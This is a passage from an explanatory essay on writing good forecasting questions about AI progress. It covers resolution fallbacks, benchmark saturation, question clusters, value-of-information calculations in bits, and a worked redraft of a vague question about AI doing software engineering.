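- **Use the first figure published within 60 days after the deadline.** The November update would count, as long as the rule excluded models released after September 30.
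- **Annul the question.** Nobody gets a wrong answer, but accurate forecasters get no credit.

The second is best here, because the forecaster wanted to know about AI in September and METR was only late. It wouldn't help if METR had stopped for good, so the rule should fall back on annulment after the 60 days.

Revised figures raise a similar problem. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* asks whether the question's author wants to predict what a source will publish or the true answer, and assumes the true answer if the author doesn't specify. Under that default, a question about US job growth in September 2026 would presumably resolve to the later figure of 3,000, not the original 60,000. The first release is less accurate but settles the question sooner. Either works if the criterion specifies which to use.

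### Short deadlines and fresh tasks

Scores on the five benchmarks compared earlier took between 6 and 25 months to rise from low or middling to high. A question about a fixed test should therefore usually resolve within about a year. A question with a later deadline needs a test to which someone keeps adding new tasks.

Metaculus once proposed an annual AGI benchmarking event that would test the most general AI systems on tasks their developers hadn't seen. Forecasters would predict the results a year ahead. Such a test measures what the researcher François Chollet calls "developer-aware generalization", the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have met before. Metaculus also wanted a graded measure of generality instead of a verdict on whether a system is AGI, so that forecasters would learn something every year.

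New tasks make scores hard to compare, though. If the best system gets 40% one year and 50% the next, AI may have improved or the tasks may have been easier. The organizers could solve this by running the previous year's winner on the new tasks.

A reader objected that people are good at making numbers go up, so a famous contest would encourage developers to improve AI's capabilities faster. At least three other people connected with the research group Rethink Priorities tentatively agreed. Metaculus called the concern valid and said it wouldn't go ahead without weighing the consequences.

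Keeping the tasks secret protects the score but doesn't answer this objection, and may strengthen it. If developers can't train on the tasks, the surest way to win is to build a more general system, which is what the reader feared. But developers already compete for customers and investors and announce results on dozens of benchmarks, so one more contest would probably add little incentive. A smaller event without prizes or publicity would add even less and would still settle forecasts.

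### Several questions instead of one

Capability, use and effects on jobs can change separately, so a forecaster who cares about all three needs at least three questions. Metaculus also recommends using several questions for any topic that fails Philip Tetlock's "clairvoyance test". A question passes if someone who could see the future perfectly could tell whether its criteria had been met. That person couldn't say whether the US will "decline as a world power", but could say whether it will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings.

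In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) show how to build such a cluster. Their project, Foretell, started with scenarios for 2025, broke each into trends that would precede it, and found measurable quantities for each trend. For rising tension between the US and China, these were trade, visas, American opinion of China, and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace.

Forecasters predicted each quantity, and the project compared the prediction with an extension of the past trend. For example, they expected trade in 2021 to be $142 billion below the trend. Dividing that by the $156 billion width of the trend's 95% confidence interval gives a "trend departure" of 0.9. The other three quantities had departures of 1.1, 0.5 and 0, so the average was 0.6. Giving trade half the weight and airspace a tenth raises the average to 0.8.

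We can't tell from the data which weights are right. Page and colleagues did not combine the trends into one number for each scenario, because a second round of weighting would magnify the errors without adding insight. By contrast, the head of Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts, writes in Luckbox's *Combining related forecasting questions into clusters can reveal bigger-picture insights* that adding up a cluster's probabilities gives a comprehensive forecast of the larger question, but he offers no evidence on how accurate such forecasts are. It is safer to publish the separate answers and decide beforehand what each combination would mean.

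### Choosing questions by how much they would teach

McCaslin and colleagues developed a way to decide which questions belong in a cluster. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and asked which earlier events would change their minds. Each interview produced a conditional tree showing the person's estimate of the risk if each event happened. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much a YES or a NO would change their belief.

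From these estimates, the researchers calculated each question's value of information, which is how much its answer should reduce uncertainty about the target on average. They measured it with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If an answer moves someone's belief in the target from p to q, the information gained is:

information = q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p))

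The result is in bits. One bit is what you learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, such as whether a fair coin landed heads. In the introductory example, the target has a probability of 30%, so there are 0.88 bits to learn. That is slightly less than for a coin, because NO is already the better guess.

A YES on the benchmark raises belief from 30% to 49%, an information gain of 0.11 bits. The table gives the same calculation for each answer.

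| | Benchmark threshold | Deployment share |
|---|---|---|
| Information from a YES | 0.11 bits | 0.69 bits |
| Chance of a YES | 55% | 15.5% |
| Information from a NO | 0.24 bits | 0.03 bits |
| Chance of a NO | 45% | 84.5% |
| Average information | 0.17 bits | 0.13 bits |

Weighting each answer by its probability gives the benchmark an average of 0.55 × 0.11 + 0.45 × 0.24, or 0.17. The forecaster learns more from the benchmark on average, even though a YES on the deployment share is six times as informative as a YES on the benchmark. This is because the deployment share will probably end in NO, and then the forecaster learns almost nothing.

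The benchmark loses its lead if developers train so hard for it that the chance of a YES without the target rises from 0.4 to 0.7, as in the earlier example. Its value then falls from 0.17 bits to 0.04, making the deployment share by far the better question.

Asking both questions is better still. If their errors are independent, the pair is worth 0.27 bits, a little less than the sum of their separate values because the answers partly repeat each other. A writer can also combine conditions within one question. McCaslin and colleagues note that requiring all of several conditions suits weak signals, and accepting any one of them suits strong signals that each miss many cases. Deployment shares are strong signals of this kind. Suppose a question resolves YES if AI's share passes the threshold in either of two industries, each with the same chances as before. If the errors in the two industries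 are independent, the question is worth 0.22 bits, more than the benchmark question.

The interview questions that resolve in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. An interview question about revenue from deep learning removed 1.7% of the superforecasters' uncertainty on average, compared with 0.27% for Kurzweil and Kapor's bet on the Turing test. Even the best question removed only 6.3%, so one answer should rarely change anyone's mind much about a risk that extends to 2100.

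These results come from eight people predicting how they would react. The researchers plan to check, as questions resolve in 2030, whether forecasters change their minds by the amounts they expected. The direction of the change can be uncertain too. The experts thought extinction would be more likely if an AI system first did serious but limited harm, such as keeping many people from voting. A reader pointed out that such harm might instead frighten governments into acting and so reduce the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that a similar group in another of its studies thought deadly warnings would lower the risk.

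The answer to a question can also change two people's forecasts a lot without bringing them closer together on average. In the introductory example, two forecasters both gave the benchmark a 55% chance, but one gave the target 30% and the other 56%. A YES would move them to 49% and 92%, much further apart, and a NO would move them to 7% and 12.5%. Weighted by the chance of each answer, the expected gap is 26 points, the same as at the start. To settle such a dispute, a writer should look for a question on which the two sides predict different answers. McCaslin and colleagues' second measure, the value of discrimination, compares the current disagreement with the disagreement expected after the answer.

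Forecasters can make these links public. Metaculus hosts four of the study's indicators as conditional pairs. For each one, people forecast the long-run risk twice, once assuming the indicator resolves YES and once assuming NO. Before the indicator resolves, readers can see how much forecasters think its result should change the risk estimate.

### Redrafting a weak question

"Will AI be able to do most software engineering by 2029?" fails the clairvoyance test. "Most" could refer to tasks, hours or jobs. "Able" doesn't specify a price or who judges the work. "By 2029" could mean by the start of the year or by the end.

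The three questions below replace it. The thresholds are judgment calls, chosen so that either answer is plausible.

| | Capability | Use | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | Will reviewers accept AI's work on half of a sample of real software tasks by December 31, 2029? | Will AI write half of the accepted fixes in 100 open-source projects in the last three months of 2029? | Will software developers' share of US jobs fall by a quarter from May 2026 to May 2029? |
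| Threshold | Accepted tasks make up at least 50% of the hours that people needed for the whole sample | AI agents wrote at least 50% of the fixes for problems that people reported | A fall of at least 25% |
| Source | A test run by METR | The projects' public records | Bureau of Labor Statistics, first published estimates |
| Fallback | Epoch AI, then any group that the AI's developer neither owns nor pays; annul if there is no result by June 30, 2030 | The projects that are still active, if at least 70 remain; otherwise annul | The bureau's own conversion if it redefines the occupation; otherwise annul |

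The rule for the capability question would require at least 300 tasks, drawn at random from work that people at 20 or more companies and projects had recently finished. The AI would get the same files and tools as those people and could cost no more than their wages. Reviewers wouldn't know whether a person or an AI did the work. Tasks would be weighted by hours to keep hundreds of tiny fixes from outweighing a few large projects. They would also have to be newer than the AI's training data. Testing on a fresh sample at the end of 2027 and again at the end of 2028 would give forecasters earlier results.

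The use question counts fixes for problems that people reported, because AI could inflate a line count by writing code nobody asked for. The count will miss AI-written fixes that programmers submit under their own names, so a NO is weak evidence. The effect question uses a share of all jobs so that a general recession won't settle it, though a slump confined to technology companies still could.

The writer should also decide in advance what the answers would mean for the original question. Because long tasks count for more, 300 tasks might be only as informative as 100 equally weighted ones, so chance could move the capability result by about 10 points either way. A result between 40% and 60% would still resolve the question, but it shouldn't change anyone's mind much.

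| Capability result | Use result | Evidence on whether AI can do most software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Above 60% | YES | Strongly for |
| Above 60% | NO | For; slow adoption or unlabeled AI work could explain the NO |
| 40–60% | YES | Weakly for |
| 40–60% | NO | Neither |
| Below 40% | YES | Neither, until someone explains the conflict |
| Below 40% | NO | Against |
| Annulled | YES | Weakly for |
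| Annulled | NO | Neither |

The table omits the jobs answer because it counts neither for nor against the forecast. Employment could fall because companies move work abroad, or rise because cheaper software makes customers want more of it. For anyone mainly concerned with programmers' jobs, the jobs question is the main one and the other two are background.

The set's biggest weakness is that the capability test might never be run. *Best practices for question writing* calls this a "trivial pathway" and cites a question about when an AI would play the video game Angry Birds better than people. Few developers still cared about the yearly contest, so the answer depended on whether anyone entered. A question writer can avoid this by arranging the test before the question opens. McCaslin and colleagues did so for one question by committing in advance to a survey of AI safety organizations in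 2030.

### The cost of precision

A full version of the capability rule would run to several hundred words, and many forecasters will read only the headline. They may imagine the AI working alone for months, although the rule's sample contains only tasks people had already defined and finished. Their forecasts would then differ from those of people who read the rule, even if both groups agreed about AI.

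The evidence that this happens is indirect. When Metaculus asked its tournament's bot builders for advice, a recurring answer was that edge cases in the criteria had caused catastrophic misses. McCaslin and colleagues collected some forecasts as snap judgments, with at most a minute per question. Their rule about an AI system taking away people's rights has five alternative conditions, each with its own percentage, and reading it would take much of that minute.

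Metaculus advises question writers to make sure the headline claims neither more nor less than the rule, and to remove any complication that doesn't make the question more insightful. This is good advice, but it conflicts with the advice to cover every edge case. A reasonable compromise is to keep a detail only if it could plausibly change the answer. The rule on who pays for the test is worth keeping because developers do fund benchmarks, but a rule about what to do if METR changes its name can be left out.

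Precise criteria also take work to apply. Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve. Even with AI help, Bosse and colleagues' expert needed 13 minutes on average for questions about ordinary news. Settling the capability test above would take 300 hours of review if reviewers spent half an hour on each of 300 AI solutions and 300 human ones.

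A platform could run a simple test of whether people read its rules. It could show half of the forecasters only the headline and the other half the full text, then compare their forecasts. If the two groups gave the same probability, either the headline would be a fair summary or the second group hadn't read the rest. Asking the second group one question about the details of the rules would show which.
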